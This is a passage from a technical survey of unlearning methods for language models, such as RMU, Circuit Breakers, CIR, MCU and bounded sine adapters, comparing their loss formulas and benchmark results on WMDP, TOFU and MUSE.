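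The two losses can also undo each other's effects. In one of Sondej and Yang's runs on hazardous cybersecurity questions, Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy for a while, but then training on the retain set abruptly reversed the gains. They suggest that the method damages general representations that the model also uses for harmless text, so the retain loss pushes the same weights back. When they stopped training as soon as loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent, neither Circuit Breakers nor gradient difference lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they had to allow a rise of 3 per cent to get a useful comparison.

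### A cosine version of RMU

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, take the opposite view of length from Sondej and Yang. They argue that direction is what matters for both forgetting and retention, and that a retain loss should tolerate "harmless changes in magnitude" caused by fine-tuning. They therefore replace both of RMU's squared distances with cosine losses:

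$$L_{\text{forget}} = 1 - \cos(h,\, c\,u), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = 1 - \cos(h,\, h_0)$$

Here u is RMU's fixed random direction. The coefficient c sets the target length in RMU, but it has no effect in this loss because the cosine is the same for every positive c. This removes a setting that is hard to tune, along with the only part of RMU's forget loss that fixed the size of the activation.

This forget loss moves activations towards a direction, while Circuit Breakers moves them away from one. Adding a long vector lowers both losses, but not equally. Suppose the original activation is at right angles to u, and training adds a vector along u that is k times as long:

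| k | Moving away (Circuit Breakers) | Moving towards u (cosine RMU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Once k exceeds 1, increasing it further reduces the loss for moving towards u more slowly than the loss for moving away. At k = 10, the slope is a tenth as steep. Growth in k is therefore slower, but it still has no limit. If training can only lengthen the added vector, a thousand steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 take k from 1 to about 4.3 when moving towards u, compared with about 6.5 when moving away.

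Any activation at right angles to the original minimises the Circuit Breakers loss. In a space of thousands of dimensions, this leaves all but one dimension available, and it permits the reversible swap of entries described earlier. The loss for moving towards u, by contrast, is zero only if every forget activation points along u. Normalisation then makes all those activations identical, so the next layer's input at that point in the network doesn't distinguish one harmful token from another.

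### Are changes in magnitude harmless?

Small changes in activation length are probably harmless, but the cosine retain loss doesn't penalise large ones either. Suppose training makes every activation at one layer ten times longer, on both forget and retain text, without changing their directions. The forget and retain losses stay the same, even though the next layer's output is now only a tenth as large relative to the residual stream.

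Research on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations as it runs, gives mixed evidence on whether to keep activation norms fixed. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that norms vary enough in some models and layers that their effect is not always negligible. But it also finds that when steering is strong, forcing activations back to their original norm can damage the model badly, and that leaving the increased norm in place often does less harm.

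Atil and colleagues tested their method on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their score combines accuracy on WMDP (W) and on MMLU (M), each corrected for guessing:

$$S = \left(1 - \frac{W - 0.25}{0.75}\right) \times \frac{M - 0.25}{0.75}$$

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
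| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The cosine version has the best score on three models. On Mistral its score is close to the maximum. Perfect forgetting with no loss of general knowledge would give 0.45 if the original model scores 58.7 per cent on MMLU, as Dang and colleagues measured for a Mistral-7B model. On Qwen the improvement over the untouched model is small.

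The method failed completely on Llama-3.1-8B, with a score of zero. That score requires either perfect accuracy on WMDP, which is implausible after unlearning, or MMLU accuracy at about the level of guessing. The model must therefore have lost its general knowledge, at least as measured by MMLU.

Runaway activation growth could cause such a collapse, but the paper reports no activation norms, so there is no way to check. Adaptive RMU scored zero on Mistral although its loss fixes the target length, so a model can collapse even when the loss takes length into account. Without the norms, we also can't tell whether magnitudes changed in the three successful cases or, if they did, whether the changes were harmless.

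The results can't isolate the effect of the cosine either, because Atil and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to adjust the retain weight α during training instead of fixing it in advance. The baselines may be weak as well. RMU left three of the four models with almost the same score as before unlearning. Dang and colleagues got much better results from Adaptive RMU on the closely related Llama-3-8B. Their results at layer 7 would give a score of 0.44 on biology alone, compared with the 0.32 that Atil and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP.

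## The dot-product loss and its clip at zero

Cosine similarity divides by the length of the current activation, so training can lower it by making the activation longer. Sondej and Yang drop that division. They also apply the loss to the output of each layer's MLP, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream. For one token, let m be the MLP's current output and $m_0$ its original output. Their "MLP-breaking" loss is

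$$L = \frac{\max(0,\; m \cdot m_0)}{\bar n^{\,2}}$$

where $\bar n$ is the average length of the original MLP outputs in that layer.

They chose MLP outputs because earlier research located most of a model's factual knowledge in the MLPs, while the residual stream also carries what the attention layers have added. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the loss works best on layers 6 to 12. Training can then skip the later layers, which makes it much faster.

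### How each part works

Suppose a layer's original output is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the average length in that layer is also 5. At the start of training m equals $m_0$, so the dot product is 25 and the loss is 1. Adding a perpendicular vector ten times as long, (−40, 30), changes the output to (−37, 34), which has a length of about 50. Its cosine similarity with the original falls from 1 to 0.10, but the dot product is −111 + 136, which is still 25, and the loss is still 1 because only a change along the original direction can lower it.

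While the dot product is positive, the gradient is $m_0/\bar n^2$, here (0.12, 0.16). If training could adjust the output directly, with a learning rate of 0.1, each step would subtract (0.012, 0.016). The output would shrink in a straight line and reach zero after 250 steps. A direct step on the cosine loss can never shorten the output.

Without the clip, the push would continue past zero at the same rate. Another 1,000 steps would take the output to (−12, −16), which points the opposite way, is four times as long as the original, and would have a loss of −4. An output of −k times the original would have a loss of −k, so the loss would have no minimum and the output could grow without limit. The clip prevents this by setting both the loss and its gradient to zero once the output is at right angles to the original.

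The clip doesn't pull back an output that has gone further, since (−12, −16) also has a clipped loss of zero. An output can overshoot because tokens share weights, so steps that lower the loss on other tokens keep moving it. The forget loss stops changing the weights only when no forget token has a positive dot product, but outputs of ordinary size can meet that condition.

The division keeps layers with long outputs from dominating the total loss. Suppose a later layer's outputs have an average length of 50. Without the division, a typical token's loss would start at 2,500 in that layer and at 25 in the earlier one, so the later layer would supply 99 per cent of the total. With it, both start at 1, but the earlier layer now has the larger gradient. The gradient lengths in the earlier and later layers are 0.2 and 0.02 with the division, and 5 and 50 without it. Dividing by $\bar n$ instead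 of its square would make the gradient lengths equal.

Sondej and Yang exclude the start-of-text token from the forget loss because breaking the model's response to it disrupts the model on all text, including harmless text. This token often has massive activations, so it could also dominate the loss. An output vector 100 times the average length would start with a loss of 10,000.

The dot-product loss does not limit growth at right angles to the original. For example, the outputs (−4, 3) and (−4,000, 3,000) both have a loss of zero. The dot product removes the incentive for such growth, but only the retain loss opposes it, and it does so indirectly.

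### Dot product, norm and cosine compared

Sondej and Yang compared three ways of disrupting Llama-3.1-8B's activations on hazardous cybersecurity text. They minimised the dot product with the original activation, the cosine similarity with it, or the activation's norm. They clipped the dot product and the cosine at zero, and applied their CIR filter, described below, to all three.

For the same amount of forgetting, the dot-product loss disrupted the model much less than the cosine loss did. Sondej and Yang link this to activation norms at layer 6, which the cosine loss increased. They plot the results as curves, with the norm axis marked from 22 to 28 and the axis for loss on Wikipedia text from 2.91 to 2.94, so the whole plot covers a difference of roughly a quarter in norm and 1 per cent in loss. The norm growth was measurable, but far smaller than the growth gradient ascent can cause.

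Minimising the norm directly would prevent growth, but it would also remove content that harmless text needs. Suppose the first entry of (3, 4) holds shared content, such as grammar or the general topic, and the second holds the hazardous fact. The norm is zero only at (0, 0), where both are gone. The dot product with (3, 4) is also zero at (3, −2.25), where the shared content is intact.

At the first step both losses push in the same direction, because m still equals $m_0$. Their directions differ when something else, such as the retain loss, holds the first entry in place. Training can then bring the dot product to zero by changing only the second entry, while the norm loss keeps pushing on the first. CIR also protects shared content, but only in the most common directions.

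An earlier experiment also counts against shrinking activations. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* reports that a method allowing only weight updates that made activations smaller didn't withstand fine-tuning.

Sondej and Yang first tried losses on the model's output. The best of these lowered the logit of the hazardous answer until it reached zero. It was very good at preventing the model from producing the answer, but the model could still recognise it in a multiple-choice question. Losses on activations prevented the model from either producing or recognising the answer.

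### Removing common components before each update

CIR, short for Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, changes the weight update instead of the loss. For a matrix W in an MLP, the ordinary update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

where $a_t$ is the activation that enters the matrix at token t, $g_t$ is the loss gradient at its output and η is the learning rate. The term for an activation a changes the matrix's response to another input b in proportion to a · b, so it also affects inputs that resemble a.

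For example, let a = (10, 1, 0) stand for a sentence about the capital of France and b = (10, 0, 1) for one about the capital of Spain. The large first entry represents what they share, such as the meaning of "capital". Since a · a is 101 and a · b is 100, unlearning the French fact changes the response to the Spanish sentence 99 per cent as strongly. If the first entry of a is set to zero when calculating the update, the two products become 1 and 0. The update then leaves the response to the Spanish sentence unchanged, but it must be about a hundred times larger to have the same effect on the French one.

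The overlap described earlier for Paris and Rome also occurs in real models. In Llama-3.2-1B, Sondej and Yang found that the update for Paris and France had a cosine similarity of 84 per cent with the update for Madrid and Spain, 32 per cent with one about the largest planet, and 6 per cent with one about Prometheus stealing fire.

CIR finds the shared part by collecting activations and gradients over the forget set. It calculates their mean and their principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and removes these from each vector. For an activation a, with $\hat\mu$ the mean scaled to length 1 and $v_i$ the components,

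$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat\mu)\,\hat\mu, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

CIR removes components common across the forget texts from both the activations and the gradients, then multiplies the two to get the update. It assumes that anything these texts share isn't specific to a hazardous fact. Sondej and Yang remove 24 activation components and 36 gradient components, and recalculate them after each pass through the forget set because they drift.

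Filtering only the activations or only the gradients achieves little. In a search that used the Circuit Breakers loss on layers 6 to 15, Sondej and Yang measured accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions after relearning. Accuracy was 54 per cent with no filtering, 52 with 24 activation components removed, 56 with 36 gradient components removed, and 37 with both.

### How much comes from the loss

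Another search gives separate results for CIR and for the new loss. The table shows percentage accuracy on cybersecurity after relearning for each range of trained layers. All runs allowed a rise of 0.5 per cent in loss on Wikipedia text and used no retain training.

| Method | 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers loss | 55.2 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 57.0 |
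| Circuit Breakers loss with CIR | 51.0 | 43.7 | 52.3 | 52.9 | 51.4 |
| MLP-breaking loss with CIR | 47.4 | 37.4 | 44.5 | 48.2 | 41.0 |

In layers 6 to 12, adding CIR lowers accuracy by 13.5 points, and changing the loss lowers it by another 6.3 points. CIR accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. Sondej and Yang attribute the rest to disrupting MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, and describe it as a 40 per cent gain.

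If the Circuit Breakers rows use the original cosine loss, as the name suggests, the last row changes two things at once, so the table can't show how much the dot product contributes by itself. The Circuit Breakers loss also reached 37 per cent in the earlier search, where it covered layers 6 to 15, so the choice of layers may matter as much as the loss.

The table also has no row for the MLP-breaking loss without CIR. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested that case on the same model, whose accuracy was 57.6 per cent before unlearning. The loss alone cut accuracy to 27.3 per cent, but relearning brought it back to 55.8. It also raised loss on Wikipedia text by 13.2 per cent, so the dot product alone does not prevent disruption. With CIR, Wikipedia loss rose by only 0.1 per cent, and accuracy was 20.2 per cent before relearning and 37.2 after.

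With CIR, the choice of loss can matter a lot. RMU with CIR ended at 50.5 per cent on the same questions, 13.3 points above MLP-breaking with CIR. On questions about the dates of historical events, however, RMU with CIR ended slightly lower, at 37.4 per cent compared with 39.4 for MLP-breaking with CIR. It also did more damage in that test, raising loss on Wikipedia text by 10.2 per cent compared with 1.0.

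### Results on hazardous knowledge

For their main test, Sondej and Yang selected WMDP questions with short, clear answers that Llama-3.1-8B could answer better than chance. They held back 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions for the final comparison. The forget set had three simple sentences for each question, which contained little besides the hazardous fact. After unlearning, they ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test for 100 epochs.

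Training with CIR and the MLP-breaking loss stopped when loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent, while gradient difference and Circuit Breakers were allowed a rise of 3 per cent. Even so, CIR reduced post-relearning accuracy on biology by 80 times as much as Circuit Breakers, the best baseline, and on cybersecurity by 30 times as much as the best baseline there.

Such large ratios mostly reflect how little the baselines achieved. If a baseline lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, a reduction of 24 points is 80 times as large. The tests by Xiao and colleagues show the absolute effect more clearly. Unlearning with CIR and the MLP-breaking loss lowered biology accuracy from 64.0 to 22.1 per cent, and relearning raised it only to 29.7 per cent.

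Sondej and Yang also say that their method, CIR, disrupts general performance 30 times less than the baselines. That figure is the ratio of the limits they set on disruption, 3 per cent for the baselines and 0.1 per cent for CIR. The higher limit allowed more forgetting, but perhaps gave the baselines little advantage after relearning, since Sondej and Yang found elsewhere that forgetting achieved through disruption is usually reversible. When they raised CIR's limit to 1 per cent on cybersecurity, it gained surprisingly little.

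CIR also works without any retain training, though less well. Without it, accuracy after relearning was 51 per cent on biology and 41 per cent on cybersecurity, within the same 0.1 per cent limit. CIR's best biology run took 5 minutes on one GPU, compared with 16 minutes for Circuit Breakers and 106 for gradient difference.

Some of the apparent relearning on cybersecurity may come from better guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the 21 questions where relearning raised accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the other questions.

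### Minor-component unlearning

CIR filters the weight update but leaves the loss unchanged, so a dot-product loss can still make the output grow. Suppose the original output is (10, 1), where the first entry is shared content, and CIR blocks every change to that entry. If the second entry becomes y, the dot product of the new and original outputs is 100 + y, so the loss reaches zero only when y is −100. The output is then ten times as long as the original. In practice, a strict disruption limit would probably end the run long before that.

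Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which Xiao and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids this by removing the shared components inside the loss:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \frac{P(m) \cdot P(m_0)}{\lVert P(m_0) \rVert^2}\right)$$

Here P removes the mean direction and the leading principal components of the original outputs. In the example, P(m) is (0, y) and P($m_0$) is (0, 1), so the loss is y, and training stops pushing y down once it reaches zero. But the loss does not measure growth in the directions that P removes. If the first entry grew from 10 to 1,000, the loss would stay the same.

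The loss also divides by the squared length of each token's own vector, where Sondej and Yang use the layer's average. Every token therefore starts with a loss of 1, and tokens with very long outputs no longer dominate, but tokens with short outputs get much larger gradients. For example, ignoring P, if a token's original output has length 0.5 and the layer's average is 5, the gradient has length 0.02 when the loss divides by the squared average and 2 when it divides by the token's own squared length. Applying P shortens the vectors further, which makes the gradient even larger.

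Xiao and colleagues designed the method after studying which changes relearning reverses. They found that ordinary unlearning mostly alters the leading components, and that relearning often undoes more than 90 per cent of the change there but much less in the minor ones. Their theory puts the recovered share of the change in a direction at about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma^2 T}$$

where σ² is the variance of the original activations in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning recovers 90 per cent of the change in a direction with variance 100, this predicts a recovery of only 2.3 per cent where the variance is 1.

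The derivation assumes that the model responds linearly to small weight changes. It also incorrectly treats the MLP-breaking loss as a pull towards a random target, as in RMU. The conclusion may still hold, because the real gradient is proportional to the original output and so is also largest in the leading directions.

The next table gives the percentage accuracy on three sets of questions after relearning. The last set is about the dates of historical events.

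| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP-breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP-breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP-breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

Adding MCU to CIR hardly changed general performance. MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point on every set, and loss on Wikipedia text stayed the same. CIR accounts for most of the drop in accuracy after relearning. Without it, MCU lowered that accuracy only from 58.8 to 57.5 per cent on biology and from 51.5 to 49.5 on dates.

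The gains on biology and cybersecurity are also small given how few questions the tests contain. If the filtered question sets are as large as Sondej and Yang's, the held-out fifth has about 40 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, so one question changes the score by about 2.5 points in cybersecurity and 3.5 in biology.

A control experiment supports the explanation, though. Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of directions from the loss but chose them differently. On cybersecurity, accuracy after relearning was 31.6 per cent with the leading directions removed, 36.9 with the next group and 37.6 with random ones. Removing random directions gave no improvement over CIR alone. The order was the same on biology, at 26.4, 29.3 and 29.7 per cent.

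Removing the mean direction from the loss also matters. When the researchers left it in, biology accuracy after relearning was 35.4 per cent, worse than with CIR alone. The number of other directions removed matters less, provided it is not too small. Biology accuracy stayed between 24.2 and 26.4 per cent when they removed between 4 and 32, but was 36.7 per cent when they removed only 2.

### Suppressing a tendency

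CIR assumes that content common to the texts in the forget set is irrelevant to what should be unlearned. This assumption fails when the target is a tendency, such as flattery or abuse, because the texts may have little in common except the behaviour to be removed. CIR would then protect that behaviour. Sondej and Yang acknowledge this limit.

*RepSelect*, a successor to CIR, weakens common components instead of deleting them. Each component has a singular value, which measures how prominent its direction is. RepSelect multiplies each leading component by the smallest singular value in the group divided by the component's own, so values of 100, 10 and 1 give multipliers of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The variant the paper now recommends finds the directions in the retain set, so it can protect general content without protecting a behaviour that occurs only in the forget set. It also divides by the squares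 of the singular values. In tests on three models, this variant removed flattery and approval of animal abuse more durably than an otherwise identical version that found the directions in the forget set.

The method also drops the dot-product loss. It calculates the gradient-ascent update over the whole forget set, filters it and applies it once. The gradient-ascent loss has no lower bound, but a single step can't keep driving it down. When the researchers used the same loss over several epochs, training became unstable. Replacing it with NPO stabilised training but gave no better results than the single step.

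Tendencies were still easier to restore than knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of each token in an abusive answer rose from 0.128 after unlearning to 0.178 after relearning. For hazardous biology, the corresponding probability rose only from 0.017 to 0.033. These figures come from the version that finds its directions in the forget set.

Atil and colleagues suppress toxic language by targeting a particular direction in the activations. They train a simple classifier at each chosen layer to distinguish toxic from harmless text, and use its weights w as the toxicity direction. The forget loss adds up the squared dot products over the set of layers I:

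$$L = \sum_{i \in I} (h_i \cdot w_i)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text. A square can't be negative, so the loss has a lower bound of zero without a clip. It reaches that bound when every activation is at right angles to its layer's toxicity direction.

Squaring the dot product also corrects overshoot. If w is (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have a loss of 9, and training moves both towards (0, 4). A clipped dot product would leave (−3, 4) unchanged. The gradient of the squared loss also shrinks as the activation's component along w approaches zero, which makes a large overshoot less likely. But like the MLP-breaking loss, the squared loss doesn't penalise growth at right angles to w, so (0, 400) also has a loss of zero.

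The classifiers found quite different directions at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarities between directions from different layers were mostly below 0.5. Atil and colleagues therefore trained nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network. In Llama, training one or two layers had little effect, while training three or more usually reduced toxicity more.

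Toxicity fell by 6 to 24 per cent across four models. The cosine loss originally designed for hazardous knowledge reduced it by only 2 to 3 per cent. The table gives a combined score that rises with lower toxicity and higher MMLU accuracy.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Squared projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
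| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The improvement is clear on Llama and small on the other three models. Llama is also the model that lost its general knowledge when the same researchers used the cosine loss to remove hazardous knowledge. Both experiments used the same retain loss, so the forget loss may have caused the collapse, but the forget data and the trained layers also differed.

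The squared projection has no upper bound, and the total loss can fall while some layers get worse. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss at some late layers rose above 80 during training, and in Olmo3-7B the late layers also got sharply worse. Atil and colleagues suggest that these layers resist the change because of how the models distribute toxicity. Another possible cause is that the activations grew longer. The loss isn't divided by the layer's typical norm, so an activation that triples in length without changing direction has nine times the loss. The retain loss compares only directions, so it wouldn't penalise that growth.

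## Bounded adapters and normalised updates

Changing the forget loss is one way to prevent runaway growth. Another is to keep gradient ascent and restrict how training can change the weights. Garg and colleagues cap every entry of the weight change, while methods with normalised updates fix the length of each training step.

### The sine and tanh adapters

An ordinary LoRA adapter leaves a pretrained matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, A and B. Garg and colleagues pass every entry of that product through a bounded function:

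$$W = W_0 + \tanh(AB^{\top}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad W = W_0 + \sin(\omega AB^{\top})$$

The frequency ω is 100 in the main experiments. Every entry of the added matrix lies between −1 and 1, however large A and B become. The objective is still gradient difference, so the forget loss still has no lower limit.

This works for an adapter because an adapter normally starts at zero, where the sine and tanh are also zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Applying the sine to the pretrained weights would scramble them. With ω = 100, a weight of 0.02 would become 0.91 and a weight of 0.04 would become −0.76. The added matrix doesn't have to be low-rank. *SineProject* (Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey, 2025) uses $W_0 + \sin(\Delta W)$, where ΔW has the same shape as $W_0$, in a model that takes images as well as text.

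Garg and colleagues put the bounded adapters only in the feedforward layers. Their divergence theorem covers only such layers, and plain LoRA also caused the most growth there. FILA, a version of LoRA that chooses the adapter's starting values for their effect on the forget set, made norms in these layers grow almost as much (245-fold). The sine adapters hardly changed the milder growth in the attention layers.

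Applying the sine requires the full matrix, which for Llama-2-7B means calculating about 45 million sines per feedforward matrix. The program does this only once per pass, however many tokens the batch contains, whereas multiplying the matrix by the token vectors takes about 45 million multiplications for each token.

### A very loose bound

Phi-1.5's feedforward matrices measure 2,048 by 8,192. If every entry of an adapter reached 1, the adapter's norm would be

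$$\sqrt{2{,}048 \times 8{,}192} = 4{,}096$$

A pretrained matrix of this shape with typical entries of 0.02 has a norm of about 82, so the change can be up to fifty times the size of the original. The first feedforward matrix could turn a normalised input of length 45 into an output of length about 185,000, and the second matrix could multiply that length by another 4,096.

The adapters in these experiments can't have come close to that limit, because a change of that size would overwhelm the original weights, and the unlearned models kept most of their ability. The bound rules out infinite growth, but something else must have kept the weight changes moderate.

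### Results on TOFU

The main test removes twenty authors from Phi-1.5 with adapters of rank 4. Overlap is the ROUGE-L match with the true answers.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Plain LoRA | 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Tanh adapter | 0.342 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
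| Sine adapter | 0.943 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Maximum entropy with plain LoRA | 0.786 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

Plain LoRA damaged performance on the retained authors more than on the forgotten ones. The sine adapter and the maximum-entropy method both reversed this without lowering utility. The maximum-entropy method uses an ordinary, unbounded adapter and replaces gradient ascent with a loss that pushes the model towards uncertainty on forget text. Both methods have p-values far above the 0.05 threshold, and a higher p-value above that threshold is not evidence of better forgetting, so on this test bounding the adapter and changing the loss work about equally well.

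The paper's text gives a more flattering comparison. It claims an improvement of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest baseline, which it identifies as LoKU, a combination of the inverted hinge loss and FILA. The forget quality it quotes for LoKU, 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, is the score for forgetting two authors. For twenty authors, LoKU scores 1.39 × 10⁻¹², and the strongest baseline is maximum entropy. On Llama-2-7B, both LoKU and the sine adapter pass the threshold, with scores of 0.295 and 0.85 respectively.

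Other numbers in the paper also conflict. The same sine experiment averages 0.722 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.021, so 0.943 can't be a typical run. The tanh adapter scores 0.342 in one table, which is above the threshold, and 0.024 in another, which is below it. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text reports forget quality of 0.85 to 0.92, but the table shows 0.42 to 0.48.

A more serious problem is that the forget quality score appears to conflict with the truth ratios behind it. The truth ratio on the forget set averages 0.48 for the sine adapter, the same as for the original model, and 0.63 for the retrained one. Yet with 400 questions, a p-value of 0.94 means that the cumulative distributions of the unlearned and retrained models are never more than about 0.04 apart. If the ratio runs from 0 to 1, as is usual in TOFU, the averages can't differ by more than about 0.04 either. At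 least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else. The overlap scores don't depend on this test and still show a clear gain over plain LoRA.

The sine adapter's results are fairly similar at other ranks. With twenty authors, forget quality stays between 0.585 and 0.658 at ranks 8, 16 and 32. With ten authors, it is between 0.203 and 0.284 at three of the four ranks, but it drops to 0.029 at rank 16.

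### Memorised passages and news articles

Removing memorised passages from GPT-Neo gives cleaner evidence, because it doesn't rely on a p-value. The table shows perplexity on ordinary text, where lower is better. Extraction scores fell from between 30.9 and 70.4 to below 2 in all the unlearned models.

| Model | Before | Plain LoRA | LoKU | Sine adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 17.8 | 129.4 | 24.0 | 22.3 |
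| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 31.8 | 14.7 | 12.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | 61.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |

The sine adapter prevents most of the damage that plain LoRA does with the same objective. LoKU, which changes the loss and the adapter's starting values, does almost as well at the smallest size and equally well at the largest. (For the middle model, the paper's main table lists a perplexity of 10.9 for the sine adapter, which would be better than before unlearning.)

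The news version of MUSE asks Llama-2-7B to forget a collection of BBC articles. Retained knowledge suffers more here.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Tanh adapter | 3.2 | 18.6 | 31.4 |
| Sine adapter | 0.8 | 5.2 | 42.1 |

With the sine adapter, the model loses nearly a quarter of the knowledge it should keep. It also does much worse on questions about the forgotten articles than a model that never saw them, which can still answer a third of the questions from other knowledge. The adapter has probably damaged the model's general ability to answer news questions.

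Garg and colleagues' table shows their method and a rival both meeting all four of the benchmark's criteria, the fourth being privacy leakage, although they call theirs the only one that does. The rival passes with a retained-knowledge score of 0.2 because the retained-knowledge criterion only requires a score above zero. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) applies the same lenient rule for retained knowledge and also requires both forget scores to be no higher than the retrained model's. Its method passes with a retained-knowledge score of 32.5, so by this standard the sine adapter's 42.1 is still competitive in late 2026. *RA²* (2026) retains more knowledge, scoring 48.97, but its verbatim recall is 31.62, well above the retrained model's 20.8.

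### Why does the sine do better than tanh?

Sine and tanh have the same bound, so the bound can't explain the difference between them. In a comparison on TOFU, a sigmoid adapter did about as well as tanh. Clipping every entry to the range −1.5 to 1.5 did slightly worse on forgetting and much worse on utility (0.35). During training, gradient norms passed 100,000 with plain LoRA, settled between 1,000 and 10,000 with tanh, and stayed between 10 and 100 with sine.

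The frequency is one likely cause. Near zero, sin(100x) is about 100x, so the sine adapter begins as a plain adapter with a hundredfold larger effect. Garg and colleagues tried frequencies (ω) from 1 to 300 and found that forget quality rose steadily until about 100, then levelled off. All of these adapters have the same bound, so the improvement must come from the larger scale or the shape of the curve. Testing a tanh adapter with the same factor of 100 would have helped to separate these two explanations, but the comparison didn't include one.

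The training settings suggest that the tanh bound had almost no effect. Garg and colleagues use AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00005, so each entry of A or B moves by about 0.05 at most over 1,000 steps. If B starts at zero and A at the usual small values, an entry of their product reaches only about 0.014 at rank 4. At that size, tanh changes the entry by less than 0.01 per cent, so the tanh and plain runs should have been nearly identical. They weren't, so either these assumptions don't hold or something other than the bound caused the difference. The sine would behave very differently, since it reaches 1 when the entry is only 0.0157.

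The sine can also produce changes that a low-rank adapter can't. Suppose the product has rows (0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.04). The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank 1. Multiplying by 100 and taking the sine gives rows (0.84, 0.91) and (0.91, −0.76), which aren't multiples of each other, so the rank is now 2. An adapter with four columns in each thin matrix could therefore alter the full matrix in far more than four directions.

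Higher rank can't be the whole explanation, because *SineProject* improves results with a change that already has full rank. It modifies the projector, a two-layer network that converts image features into input for a language model. With an ordinary projector, unlearning harmful content also made the model refuse harmless questions. The sine version reduced these refusals by up to 15 per cent without weakening the unlearning. A tanh version also beat the ordinary projector.

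Garg and colleagues attribute that result to better conditioning. The projector's Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of its output with respect to its weights, and its condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. During ordinary unlearning, the condition number rises by three to four orders of magnitude. Their theorem shows that the sine keeps most of these slopes bounded, but this doesn't by itself bound the condition number, because the smallest singular value can approach zero.

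Nor does a bounded adapter guarantee bounded gradients. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, the gradient for A is

$$\nabla_A L = \left(G \odot \omega\cos(\omega AB^{\top})\right) B$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The cosine can't exceed 1, but B has no limit, and neither does G. The small gradients are therefore a measured result that the formula doesn't ensure. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a simple penalty on weight size would work as well.

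### Giving every step the same length

The bounded adapter limits where the weights can end up. A normalised update limits how far they move at a time, by dividing the gradient g by its own length:

$$\Delta\theta = -\alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here θ stands for all the trained weights. A gradient of length 100,000 and one of length 0.001 both produce a step of length α. Normalising the update is stronger than gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shortens long gradients but leaves short ones unchanged.

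Normalising the updates stops gradient ascent from accelerating, but the gap between the logits still grows. In the earlier two-token example, with a starting probability of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, each normalised step shifts the gap by 0.14. Training reaches even odds in 33 steps instead of 515 because the early steps are no longer tiny. After 10,000 steps the gap is about 1,410, compared with about 1,900 for plain ascent.

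Normalising updates also cancels remedies that rely on the gradient shrinking. NPO's gradient has the same direction as ascent's and differs only in length, so with normalised updates its gap would also be 1,410 instead of about 8. A loss that stops completely fares better, because a zero gradient has no direction. Until then, however, each step has its full length, even if only one token still contributes to the gradient.

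### MUDMAN

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, added normalisation because gradients became too small. Late in their runs the gradient norms shrank and unlearning slowed down. This contrasts with the growth that Garg and colleagues saw, and normalisation deals with both. (CIR, the later method from two of the same researchers, also rescales its forget updates.)

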